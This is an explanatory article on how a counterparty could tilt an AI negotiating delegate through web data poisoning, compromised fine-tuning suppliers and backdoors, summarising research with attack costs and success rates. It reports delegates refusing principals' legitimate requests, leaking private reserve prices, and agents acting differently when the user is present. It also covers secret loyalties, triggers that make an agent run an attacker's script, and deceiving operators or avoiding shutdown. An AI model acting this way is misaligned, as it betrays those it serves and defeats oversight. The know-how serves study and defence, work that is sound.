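# Buying influence over an AI delegate's training through data, fine-tuning and backdoors

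## What does it mean to tilt an AI delegate before a negotiation?

An AI delegate is an AI system that negotiates for someone else. Most delegates today combine a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce its own, with software for sending messages, placing calls or completing purchases. Tilting a delegate means making a lasting change to its behaviour before talks begin, so that it favours a party it does not represent. Someone could do this by planting text that the model will learn from, paying or compromising the people who train it, or installing a hidden trigger that makes it concede. The subject draws on research into tampering with language models and separate research on bargaining through agents.

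### The parties

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes the ordinary arrangement, in which a principal briefs the delegate and receives the result. The counterparty talks to the delegate in a separate channel, never sees the briefing, and may want something that conflicts with it. In the paper's worked example, a used-car seller asks $15,000, would accept $12,000, and tells her delegate to keep both that minimum and her eagerness to sell private.

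Tampering adds another role, the hidden beneficiary, which is the party that the altered model secretly favours. It may be the counterparty, or somebody with a stake in the outcome who never joins the talks. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users, and calls that actor the "principal". Li and Shi use the same word for the party whom the agent is supposed to serve. This section uses "principal" in that older sense, to mean the car seller and not whoever paid for the tampering.

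Unlike an adviser, a delegate also acts without anyone reviewing its moves first. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play a three-player trading game with help from a language model. The same model served as an Advisor that proposed moves, a Coach that criticised the player's own moves, and a Delegate that acted for the player. Players liked the Advisor best (44%, against 19% for the Delegate), but only access to the Delegate significantly raised groups' total earnings, because people with an Advisor or Coach kept changing or ignoring good suggestions. That habit cost them money in the experiment, but it would presumably have protected them if the model had been tampered with, since a player who overrides good advice will override some bad advice too.

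### Who can reach which stage

Developers build a delegate in stages, each building on the last. In pretraining, the developer gathers a huge body of mostly public text and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its responses, until it predicts that text well. Much of the text comes from the open web, so anyone who can publish there can in principle add to the training data. Data poisoning means placing examples in training data to change the resulting model. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on defending models against hidden tampering, profiles the likely attackers and the methods available to them. It describes terrorist groups as having moderate skill and tight budgets, and the only method it lists for them is poisoning public datasets.

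Fine-tuning comes next and uses much smaller, curated datasets, such as sample dialogues or records of good negotiations. Fewer people can reach this stage. They include the developer's staff, the firms that supply the data, and any company that adapts an existing model for bargaining. *AI Integrity* says that insiders have direct access to training infrastructure and data, and that states have the means to recruit insiders or compromise suppliers. Li and Shi put fine-tuning to honest use by giving a large model written loyalty instructions and then fine-tuning two much smaller models to imitate it. If fine-tuning can transfer loyalty to the principal from one model to another, someone with the same access could use it to make a model disloyal.

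Preference training is fine-tuning on judgements of which of two answers is better. Paid raters supply many of these judgements, and other AI models supply some. According to Li and Shi, training on human preferences teaches models, without anyone intending it, to defer to whoever is speaking, who in a negotiation is often the counterparty.

The deployment instructions, or system prompt, come last. The company that runs the product writes this text, which the model reads before each conversation. The principal's wishes usually enter only at this stage, after many strangers have had a chance to influence the model. Li and Shi point out that customers who reach a model only through its developer's interface have no other way to influence it.

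A few people can influence nearly every part of a model's training. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the threat, identifies the most worrying actors as states and the executives and technical leads at AI companies, who have direct access to training infrastructure and can bypass monitoring. Its author also observes that later training may erase what an attacker inserted earlier. Tampering should therefore work best at the very end of training, but developers keep updating their leading models, so even late tampering may be erased.

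### Bias, backdoor and secret loyalty

Suppose the car seller's delegate gives away $1,000 it could have kept. Several faults could explain this, and they call for different remedies. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, which summarises the paper by Kwon and colleagues, sorts secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of conditions under which the behaviour appears, from a narrow trigger defined by the attacker to the model's own continuous assessment of the context. Action-space breadth is the range of acts the loyalty can produce, from a single act specified in advance to acts the model chooses using its own judgement. The same dimensions help classify faults that involve no loyalty.

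| | When it appears | What the delegate does | In the car sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| General bias | In most or all talks | Leans the same way every time | Settles low with every buyer |
| Fixed-trigger backdoor | Only when the trigger is present | Performs one act fixed in training | Accepts the first offer from one particular dealer |
| Secret loyalty, broad form | Whenever the model assesses that there is an opening | Selects whatever would help the hidden beneficiary | Haggles normally, but steers price, timing or contract terms towards that dealer |

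A general bias helps the competitors of a buyer of influence as much as it helps the buyer. It would still suit a party that takes the same side in thousands of deals, such as a dealership chain or an insurer. A backdoor is more selective, because the delegate behaves normally except when it encounters a trigger, which can be a word, a situation or an identity.

The categories overlap, since a backdoor that serves a particular actor is also a narrow secret loyalty. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) defines this kind of loyalty statistically, by comparing a tampered model with the baseline model it came from. The tampered model must be measurably more likely than the baseline to produce outputs that favour actor A when an activation condition *c* holds, and must show no such shift otherwise. The definition also requires that the change precede deployment,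 that the model not reveal it, and that it do harm when active. In the paper's demonstration, A was a politician, *c* was evidence that the user held extreme views that would help A if acted upon, and the harm was encouraging the user to act on them. Lamerton and Roger installed the behaviour by fine-tuning, and tests that used only the model's inputs and outputs had trouble finding it.

That experiment shows that the narrow kind is feasible, though in a setting very different from price negotiation. The broad kind is much harder to train, because the model would have to work out what the hidden beneficiary wants in situations the attacker never foresaw. Whether anyone can do this reliably with current methods is an open question. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* nonetheless lists among its main concerns a model that pursues a hidden goal all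 the time, with no password needed to trigger it.

Neither dimension records whether anyone intended the tilt. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* treats where a hidden motive came from and what it aims at as separate questions. Kwon and colleagues cite a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive queries. This behaviour favours a particular person, but it does not by itself establish that someone arranged it.

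### Pressure during the talks

Once a conversation has begun, a counterparty has other ways to win concessions, such as flattering the delegate, inventing a deadline, or slipping instructions into a message in the hope that the model will follow them. In Li and Shi's example, the buyer asks for the lowest acceptable price, and the delegate reveals that it is $12,000. The buyer then makes a final offer of $11,500 in cash. The delegate agrees and volunteers that the seller seems motivated.

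Nobody tampered with that delegate. Anyone reading the transcript can see the pressure, any other buyer could have applied it, and it ends with the conversation. A tilt is in the model's weights before the first message and remains there for the next negotiation, and the party that benefits may never need to apply any pressure.

A tilted delegate is hard to spot because untampered delegates also fail often. Li and Shi ran 13 leading models through 36 scenarios under three sets of instructions. Nine models harmed the principal in roughly a fifth of cases or fewer. Three did so in more than half, mostly by refusing the principal's own legitimate requests. On fresh scenarios, even the better group leaked a fact they were meant to withhold in 18% of runs. The test is small, and Li works for Pine AI, which sells such agents, though the result is unfavourable to them. *Your Agent Acts Differently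 When You're Around* (2026) also reports misaligned behaviour in negotiating agents, and finds that they behave differently depending on whether the user is present.

A poor deal is weak evidence of tampering, and so is generosity to the other side. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, ordinary delegates raised the earnings of unassisted counterparts by 21.6% because they proposed better trades for everyone. The relevant comparison is the one in Lamerton and Roger's definition, between the suspect model and an untampered baseline, with and without the suspected condition.

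### Delegates already at work

Companies already sell delegates, and Li and Shi list several. Pine AI negotiates bills and cancels subscriptions by phone, and Google's "Ask for Me" calls small businesses about prices and availability. Voice agents in the Qwen app and Honor's YOYO assistant book restaurants and appointments, and 11x.ai runs outbound sales. Zhu and colleagues name OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Google's Gemini Agent Mode as general products that act without approval at each step. Most of these tasks are small, and several involve asking rather than bargaining.

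In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold real belongings for 69 of its employees in a week-long office marketplace. The delegates struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and no human signed off on any of them. Anthropic says it does not think people should deploy agents this way. The company also ran parallel versions of the market that randomly gave some employees a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. The people with the weaker model did not notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals by the two models scored 4.05 and 4.06.

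The experiment suggests that a principal's satisfaction is a poor guide to how well a delegate has served them, although it tested weak delegates rather than tilted ones, and the participants were volunteers trading cheap goods with colleagues. Once Anthropic allowed for their higher asking prices, employees who told their delegates to bargain hard gained no statistically significant advantage, whereas the choice of model clearly mattered. If that holds more widely, those who shape the model have more influence over the price than the principal who instructs it.

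### Rival values and lasting settlements

Tilting a delegate would matter more if delegates came to negotiate for whole communities. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) anticipates that AI systems may replace humans in negotiating contracts and in diplomacy, and asks how to stop agents from manipulating such talks by falsely claiming principled commitments. Such negotiations need not be about money. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, defines moral trade as trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In his example, Victoria, a vegetarian, agrees to give 1% of her income to fight global poverty if Paul, who cares about poverty but not about animals, stops eating meat. Both think the deal makes the world better. Even direct opponents can trade. If a supporter and an opponent of gun control are each about to give $1,000 to rival campaigns, they can agree to give the money to a charity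 they both like instead. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, made a similar case for compromise between value systems that compete for power.

Ord's analysis also shows how a tilt could affect the choice among agreements that both sides would accept. He scores each possible agreement twice, once by each party's moral view, and marks the default, which is what happens without a deal. A party acting freely will reject anything worse than its default. Among the agreements that remain, some are Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative is better for one side and at least as good for the other. Suppose the default is worth 2 to each side, and the Pareto-optimal agreements are worth (6, 3), (5, 5) and (3, 6) to the first and second party. Ord leaves the choice among them to bargaining. A tilted delegate for the first party could settle on (3, 6). This agreement would pass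 both obvious checks, because it is Pareto optimal and better for the principal than no deal, but the principal would gain only 1 when it could have gained up to 4.

*Convergence and Compromise*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes a scenario in which a majority with conventional values turns the Milky Way into its own utopia, while a minority that wants the greatest possible total of wellbeing takes the other reachable galaxies. "Superintelligence delegates" would search for such bargains and iron-clad contracts would enforce them, though the essay warns that threats or a concentration of power could spoil the result. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) explains how a settlement might last. The parties would build an AI system with at least human-level general ability and the goal of enforcing the agreement. They would store copies of its weights in several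 places and periodically reload the original to check that its successors had not drifted. These measures would protect unfair terms as well as fair ones.

A tilt therefore seems more valuable when a bargain is rare and irreversible, though this is an inference rather than a finding. It starts from Ord's remark that parties who can check on each other and call off the deal have a reason to behave, provided that enough rounds lie ahead. Suppose that a tilt brings in a gain *g* per deal and that the principal discovers it with probability *p* after each one. The expected total gain before discovery is *g*/*p*, or the gain from ten deals if *p* is one in ten. In a single binding settlement, the whole gain arrives at once, and discovering the tilt afterwards recovers nothing. A single settlement also makes comparison harder. Anthropic could measure its weaker model's handicap because it ran the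 same market four times, but a constitutional settlement will happen only once.

An attack on a settlement of that size would also be harder in some ways. Principals will spend far more on checking a delegate than they would before selling a bicycle, and the attacker gets one attempt, on a model that may not exist yet. The treaties in *Persistent Path-Dependence* also assume that each side can read the weights of the other's AI systems to verify what they are built to do. People who can do that could presumably inspect their own negotiators in the same way. Communities would then be exposed only if they sign binding agreements before such inspection works.

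## Can a counterparty tilt a delegate by planting text on the public web?

A counterparty that publishes text online might get it into the corpus on which a developer pretrains a model. It does not control which pages the developer collects, which ones remain after filtering, or how the developer trains the model afterwards. Recent experiments show that planted text can install hidden behaviour in models much smaller than today's leading ones, and that some of this behaviour survives later training. None of these experiments has produced a delegate that makes concessions in a negotiation.

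### From web page to corpus

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), puts each monthly release at roughly 2 billion items. The archive still covers only part of the web. Its automated crawl favours domains that many other sites link to and leans heavily towards English (Mozilla Foundation, 2024). Common Crawl also does little curation, because it wants researchers to be able to study even the unpleasant material.

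Site owners also have some control over what AI companies collect. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a paper on an openly licensed text collection, notes a sharp rise from mid-2023 in websites that block AI crawlers. Developers then filter the text that remains. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* reports that each company does this in its own way, so text that passes one company's filter may fail another's. Filtering at this scale is much less thorough than vetting. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on hidden tampering, calls it impractical for any single organisation to fully check the public data and ready-made models it relies on.

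Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated an outsider's odds for one route, the comment sections of other people's websites. They multiplied three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The first figure comes from a scan of 181,857 archived pages, 3.4% of which had a comment section. For the other two, the researchers swapped planted text into archived copies of such pages, so they didn't have to post anything on live sites. They then ran the copies through the open-source tools behind Dolma 3, a public training corpus. About one attempt in 750 would succeed.

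Most attempts fail at the first step, because so few pages have a comment section. The filters then reject almost 95% of the poisoned pages that reach them, but they do not detect the poison itself. They assess each page as a whole and do not check comments separately, so pages with their original comments survived at a similar rate (7.2%, against 5.5% for poisoned pages). The same analysis ruled out automated advertising as a route, because the adverts' text never appears in the crawler's stored copy of the page. Graf and colleagues caution that they tested only one filtering pipeline, that private developers may crawl and filter differently, and that websites may have defences against automated posting that an archived page does not show.

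Earlier work on the cost of poisoning focused on a few well-known sources. As Graf and colleagues recount, Carlini and others showed that an attacker could buy lapsed web addresses that published datasets still pointed to, or edit Wikipedia. That 2023 study estimated that up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens (the words and word fragments in which developers measure text) could be manipulated, which would be about 0.27% of an earlier version of Dolma. It made poisoning look affordable, since an attacker could concentrate on sources that developers were known to use. But such sources are small. Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, about half the share that Graf and colleagues think comments could reach.

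### A fixed number of documents

Until 2025, researchers mostly expressed the amount of planted text an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data. Zhang and others reported in 2024 that poisoning 0.1% of a pretraining corpus could install a backdoor, and that one type, which makes the model produce nonsense, survived both fine-tuning and preference training in models of up to 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights). If attackers need a fixed percentage, large models are fairly safe, because even 0.1% of their training text is an enormous amount.

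Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using a fixed amount of computing well. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in total.

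The poisoned documents trained the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted the attack as working if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

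The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. They used an open model with 6.9 billion parameters and resumed its pretraining from the halfway point. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. When they continued training on only clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a speed that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. They had only three such cases and draw no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last.

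The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. These findings apply to suppliers of fine-tuning data rather than strangers who post text on the web.

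The figure of 250 is widely quoted, often without its main qualification. Souly and colleagues measured the pretraining backdoors before any of the later training that turns a raw model into a product, and they say they did not demonstrate an end-to-end attack.

### A planted action that survived later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. This later training consisted of fine-tuning on examples, preference training, and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and a program rewards correct results. The poison was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a script from an address the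 attacker controls.

The study compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was ordinary text, any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's own request. The table gives attack success rates after all the training, averaged over three runs, for the more effective of the two poison designs.

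| Model size | Ordinary trigger: at least once in 32 attempts | Ordinary trigger: per attempt | Rare trigger: at least once in 32 attempts | Rare trigger: per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the 32-attempt figures because a deployed agent meets many users and the attacker needs only one success. That reasoning applies to a hacker, and also to a counterparty that meets the same product in thousands of small deals. For a rare, binding settlement, the per-attempt rate matters more, and even the highest such rate in the study is close to 50%.

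The poisoned models almost never issued the command on prompts without the trigger, and they scored about as well as clean models on standard tests. Later training did little to remove the backdoor. In most cases it showed up clearly only after fine-tuning had taught the model the format in which agents receive requests.

Lower doses worked far less well. With the 4-billion model and the rare trigger, a single run at 0.1% succeeded on 20.0% of prompts within 32 attempts. The success rate was 0.8% at a dose of 0.01% (50,000 documents) and 1.4% at 0.0005% (2,500 documents). Hu and colleagues attribute the higher rate at the lower dose to noise. They correctly conclude that the backdoor persists at the lowest dose, since the same tasks without the trigger gave 0%, but it would be close to useless to an attacker. With 250 documents, the number that sufficed for Souly and colleagues, every run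 ended at 0.0%, regardless of trigger or model size.

### What the results imply for a large corpus

Part of the gap between the two studies comes from counting documents rather than tokens. The Souly documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to about 420,000. The Hu documents averaged about 200 tokens, going by the reported doses, so 2,500 of them come to about 500,000. With a similar volume of poison, the Souly experiments produced a reliable backdoor, while the Hu experiments produced one that hardly ever fired. The backdoored behaviours differed, and only the Hu models had gone through later training, so either difference could explain the result.

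Results from Souly and colleagues support the claim that, for simple behaviours measured straight after pretraining, an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents however large the model and its corpus. The main Hu experiment supports a narrower claim, that larger models are more susceptible to the same amount of poison. All three model sizes in that experiment were trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same 0.1% of poison, so it cannot show whether an attacker would need more poison for a larger corpus.

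Some smaller runs in the same paper did vary the corpus, and they fit neither rule. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, the success rate within 32 attempts was 0.6% for the smallest model, trained on 15 billion tokens, 20.8% for the middle one, on 40 billion, and 0.8% for the largest, on 100 billion. These results support few conclusions, because each comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the largest model at the full dose ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

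The choice of rule matters a lot for a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. The table shows three cases, and its last column applies the one-in-750 estimate for comment sections.

| Assumption | Poisoned tokens | Documents | Pages to attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant number, at the Souly dose | 420,000 | 250 | about 190,000 |
| Constant number, at the full Hu dose | 100 million | about 500,000 | about 380 million |
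| Constant share of 0.1% | 10 billion | about 50 million | about 38 billion |

Automated posting could achieve the first case, as Graf and colleagues point out. The last would take many times more pages than a monthly Common Crawl release contains. All three figures are also optimistic for the attacker, because they assume that each comment holds a whole poisoned document. The comments Graf and colleagues tested averaged 37.5 words, a small fraction of the length of a Souly document, and neither study shows that 250 texts of that length would be enough. An attacker with its own websites could publish longer texts, but would then depend on the crawler finding them and the filters accepting them.

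Neither planted behaviour makes the delegate concede. A delegate that produces gibberish when a certain dealer's name comes up would stall the sale, and the seller would notice at once. A delegate that runs an attacker's script might leak the seller's private minimum price, which would be serious, but it would bargain as before. Both behaviours are also simple to learn, because gibberish requires no understanding of the conversation and the command is the same every time. To concede well, a delegate must know what is being offered, which side it represents, and how much it can give away without arousing suspicion. Hu and colleagues call it an open question whether behaviour that goes beyond a memorised string can survive later training as well as theirs did.

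### Shifting beliefs and values without a trigger

A counterparty might tilt a delegate without a trigger, by publishing text meant to shift a model's overall beliefs or values. This untriggered seeding would produce a general bias rather than a backdoor. For example, a lorry manufacturer could fill the web with praise of its lorries, so that haulage firms' delegates enter negotiations already valuing the lorries more highly.

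Graf and colleagues tested something close to this by pretraining models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with short passages favouring one company over a rival (Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, Pfizer over Moderna). They then checked which company's name each model assigned a higher probability in statements that were not in its training data. When these passages made up 0.1% of tokens, the largest model assigned the favoured company the higher probability 71.5% of the time, against 52.5% for a clean model of the same size. With a hundredth as much planted text, there was still a shift of 11.2 percentage points.

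Clean fine-tuning removed most of the effect. In the largest model, the 19-point shift fell to 2.6 points. The smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

Hu and colleagues found the opposite, with more of the backdoor remaining at the end in larger models. One possible explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning data keeps adjusting how a model compares things and gives advice but never includes the trigger, so it doesn't affect the backdoor. Neither study tested this, and both used small models. If this explanation is right, broad persuasion through public text should fade as models grow, while narrow backdoors should become a greater concern.

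Brand preference is relevant to bargaining because a buyer's delegate that overrates a product may overpay for it. But the study involved no negotiation, and a small change in which brand name a model rates as more likely is weak evidence that prices would change.

Other researchers have tried to change how models behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models come to act like the AI systems described in their training text. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens and added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems acted either well or badly in high-stakes situations. In the test, the model chose between two actions, one of which was misaligned (for example, deceiving its operators or avoiding shutdown).

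The baseline model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Documents about badly behaved AI raised this to 51%, and documents about well-behaved AI cut it to 9%. The reduction carried over to questions on topics the documents had not covered, where the rate fell from 40% to 6%, but the increase did not carry over.

The model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose badly in 9% of cases, against 34% for the baseline, after the same later training and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the baseline, although Tice and colleagues report that some ways of adding such text late in pretraining did lasting harm. An attacker who wants a delegate to be too generous might have an easier time, since generosity looks like good conduct and later training might not remove it. This is speculation, because the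 questions were about safety, each had two fixed answers, and Tice and colleagues describe the test as simplistic.

The amount of text is a bigger obstacle for an outsider. One per cent of a 10-trillion-token corpus is 100 billion tokens. Tice and colleagues got nearly the same benefit by adding about 500 million tokens in the last one per cent of pretraining. But developers choose the text for that stage more carefully, and an outsider cannot control when a web page is used in training.

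Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, give a reason to doubt that planted motives last, in a setting closer to commerce. Midtraining is an extra round of pretraining, on documents the developer selects, before fine-tuning. They used it to give models of up to 110 billion parameters one of two motives for choosing which ship to send on a trading run. One was to pick the cheapest ship, and the other was to follow a charter of rules even when that cost more. They then fine-tuned the models on examples where both motives led to the same choice, and tested them on cases where the motives conflicted.

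After training on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, the largest model followed it 90% of the time. The researchers then changed 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples (2%, or fewer than 100,000 tokens) to favour profit, and the figure fell to 13%. The altered model also began choosing the charter's ship less often as the extra cost rose, but in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

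A developer that fine-tunes a delegate on examples of firm bargaining would probably remove a lean towards generosity that came from the web, as long as the examples include cases where a firm negotiator and a generous one would choose differently. If they are all easy deals that either would accept, the lean could survive. Anybody who can slip a few examples into the fine-tuning data has much more influence over the delegate than somebody who can only publish web pages.

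Advocates of a moral cause might want to instill values instead, for example so that delegates in a moral trade put more weight on animal suffering. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an open attempt to do this, using documents with about 5 million tokens relevant to compassion for animals. It raises the same concern that later training might remove such values.

### The Pravda network

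The best-known real case is Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites that republishes Russian propaganda in very large quantities. Commentators call its presumed aim "LLM grooming". Reports about it often fail to distinguish retrieval, in which a chatbot searches the web while answering and repeats what it finds, from training, in which the text changes the model's weights. For example, Meduza's headline *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training data, but the article quotes the monitoring company NewsGuard, which accuses Pravda of "deliberately infiltrating the retrieved data" of chatbots.

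A delegate that looks up market prices before a negotiation could read a planted page and open with a bad offer. Planting the page takes far less effort than poisoning a training corpus, and it can work the day the page goes up. This is not a tilt, though, because the model has not changed, and the company that runs the delegate can block the site once somebody notices.

Evidence that Pravda has affected training is thinner. DFRLab found 37 articles from the network's English-language site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab cites the Souly experiments as a reason for alarm, and 40,000 is 160 times the 250 documents used in them. But the comparison is weaker than that ratio suggests, because Souly and colleagues taught models to respond to a trigger with gibberish, whereas Pravda's articles compete with everything else in the training data about Ukraine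 or NATO. DFRLab also says that a full retrain is the only remedy for poisoned weights, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that Souly and colleagues saw the backdoor weaken under clean training.

DFRLab also could not test whether any model had absorbed Pravda's articles. Its method was to give a model the first sentence of a known article and see whether it produced the rest. This works best on base models, which have had no training after pretraining. The large base model available, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, has a knowledge cut-off of December 2023, before Pravda published most of its material.

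Older propaganda gave mixed results. The model reproduced almost word for word a press release from a Chinese state broadcaster and an article about Ukrainian "biolabs" by the Russian state broadcaster RT. Common Crawl had archived the RT article at least 17 times in 2023. But the model reproduced nothing from a website belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held almost 10,000 of that site's pages. DFRLab takes this as a sign that Meta's filters may keep out material that the archive contains, though a model can also be trained on a text without memorising it. Several sites in a Chinese network failed because their design left the crawler with empty pages.

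Reciting an article when given its first sentence also shows only that the model memorized the article, not that it believes it. The model may or may not answer an ordinary question about biolabs differently, let alone negotiate differently with a Russian counterparty.

DFRLab and Graf and colleagues both expect the danger to be greater in languages with less text online, where the same number of planted pages makes up a larger share of a model's training data. Graf and colleagues add that developers who publish their data sources and filters give attackers more information to use. A small community that relies on an open model in its own language could therefore be easier to target than a large company that uses a leading commercial model.

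## Can it tilt a delegate through paid or compromised fine-tuning suppliers?

Few enough people produce fine-tuning data that a counterparty could approach them directly. The counterparty could bribe them, buy their company, get its own people hired or break into their systems. In experiments, fewer than a hundred altered examples have installed a backdoor. Results conflict on whether the backdoor then survives training on other suppliers' data. None of these experiments involved bargaining.

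### Who supplies the later training

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of attacker access. Some attackers can add examples to the training data, which is the access most studies assume. Some can edit the model's weights directly. Some can publish an adapter, a small set of extra weights that people download and attach to a model. Others can use only a developer's fine-tuning service, where customers upload data and see the resulting model's answers but never its weights.

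The table applies this to the suppliers a delegate depends on. The last two columns are inferred from each supplier's access, because research on these attacks mostly assumes that the attacker already has access.

| Supplier | What it can change | Likeliest approach by a counterparty | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-labelling firm | Large batches of example dialogues and preference judgements, often for several developers | Hack it or buy a stake | Customers check the batches, and the firm could lose all of them |
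| Individual contractor | A small part of one batch | Bribe the contractor, or apply for the job | The contractor doesn't choose the task and may not know which model it is for |
| Company that adapts a model for negotiation | All the fine-tuning data, the deployment instructions and the tests | Pay it or buy it | Its reputation, if customers ever compare results |
| Publisher of a modified open-weight model | All the weights | Become a publisher | Somebody has to choose that version |
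| Developer's employee | Potentially data, training code and weights | Bribe, coerce or plant someone | Access controls and colleagues' reviews |

Contractors are the easiest suppliers to reach. Souly and colleagues note that developers often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, and that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of poisoning the web. In their experiments, the success of fine-tuning backdoors depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. If a hundred are enough, one contractor could plausibly write them all, or several could each write a few. But the contractors would need the right assignment, since someone hired to write legal summaries has no opportunity to teach a model how to bargain over cars. Even with the right assignment, reviewers may discard a dialogue in which the seller gives in for no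 reason.

A company that adapts an existing model for negotiation has no such difficulty. It decides what good bargaining looks like, writes the examples and runs the tests, and often nobody trains the model after it. It may also do business with both sides. Suppose a firm sells delegates to tenants and rent-setting software to landlords. A landlords' association could offer the firm a large software contract and ask only that the tenants' delegates be "reasonable". The effect on tenants would be the same whether or not bribery law covered the arrangement.

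Intent would also be hard to prove. Li and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning examples could weaken a model's safety training. A company whose delegate bargains badly could therefore blame an unlucky choice of data, and that explanation might be true.

Employees of a leading developer have the deepest access, but few counterparties other than governments could use it. A car dealer could not realistically recruit an engineer at an AI company, and the gain from selling cars would not justify the risk. More people have deep access when several organisations share the training. Decentralised fine-tuning divides the computation among participants who each use their own machines, and one of them might be hostile. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* reports a backdoor planted this way that still worked in 60% of cases after safety training.

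### Exposed suppliers and interested owners

The best-documented recent intrusion at a training-data supplier was at Mercor, which recruits lawyers, bankers, doctors and other experts to produce data for AI developers. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). Mercor confirmed a security breach that may have exposed sensitive company and user data, and said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the same attack.

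The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) describes how the attackers got in. A hacking group called TeamPCP first compromised Trivy, a widely used security scanner, which gave it the credentials of a maintainer of LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. In late March 2026, the group used those credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which were available for about 40 minutes and collected passwords and access keys from machines that installed them. Mercor's customers were thus exposed through the compromise of Trivy, two steps removed from the company they had hired.

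Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. Reports said the data also included customers' datasets and details of their secret projects, but Nolan treats these reports as unconfirmed.

Both articles concern stolen data. Neither reports that anyone altered training data or mentions a customer checking for changes. Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. The Next Web describes a worry that competitors could learn how developers select and label their data.

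Theft could still make later tampering easier. Depending on the account, credentials that let a thief copy a file may also let them change it. The stolen material may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 current and former contractors and customers, along with recorded interviews and identity documents, which could help someone find a contractor to bribe or blackmail. But the attackers appear to have hit Mercor as one of many targets and then looked for money. Changing a dataset unnoticed would take more patience, and the attacker would need to know which batch was going to which model.

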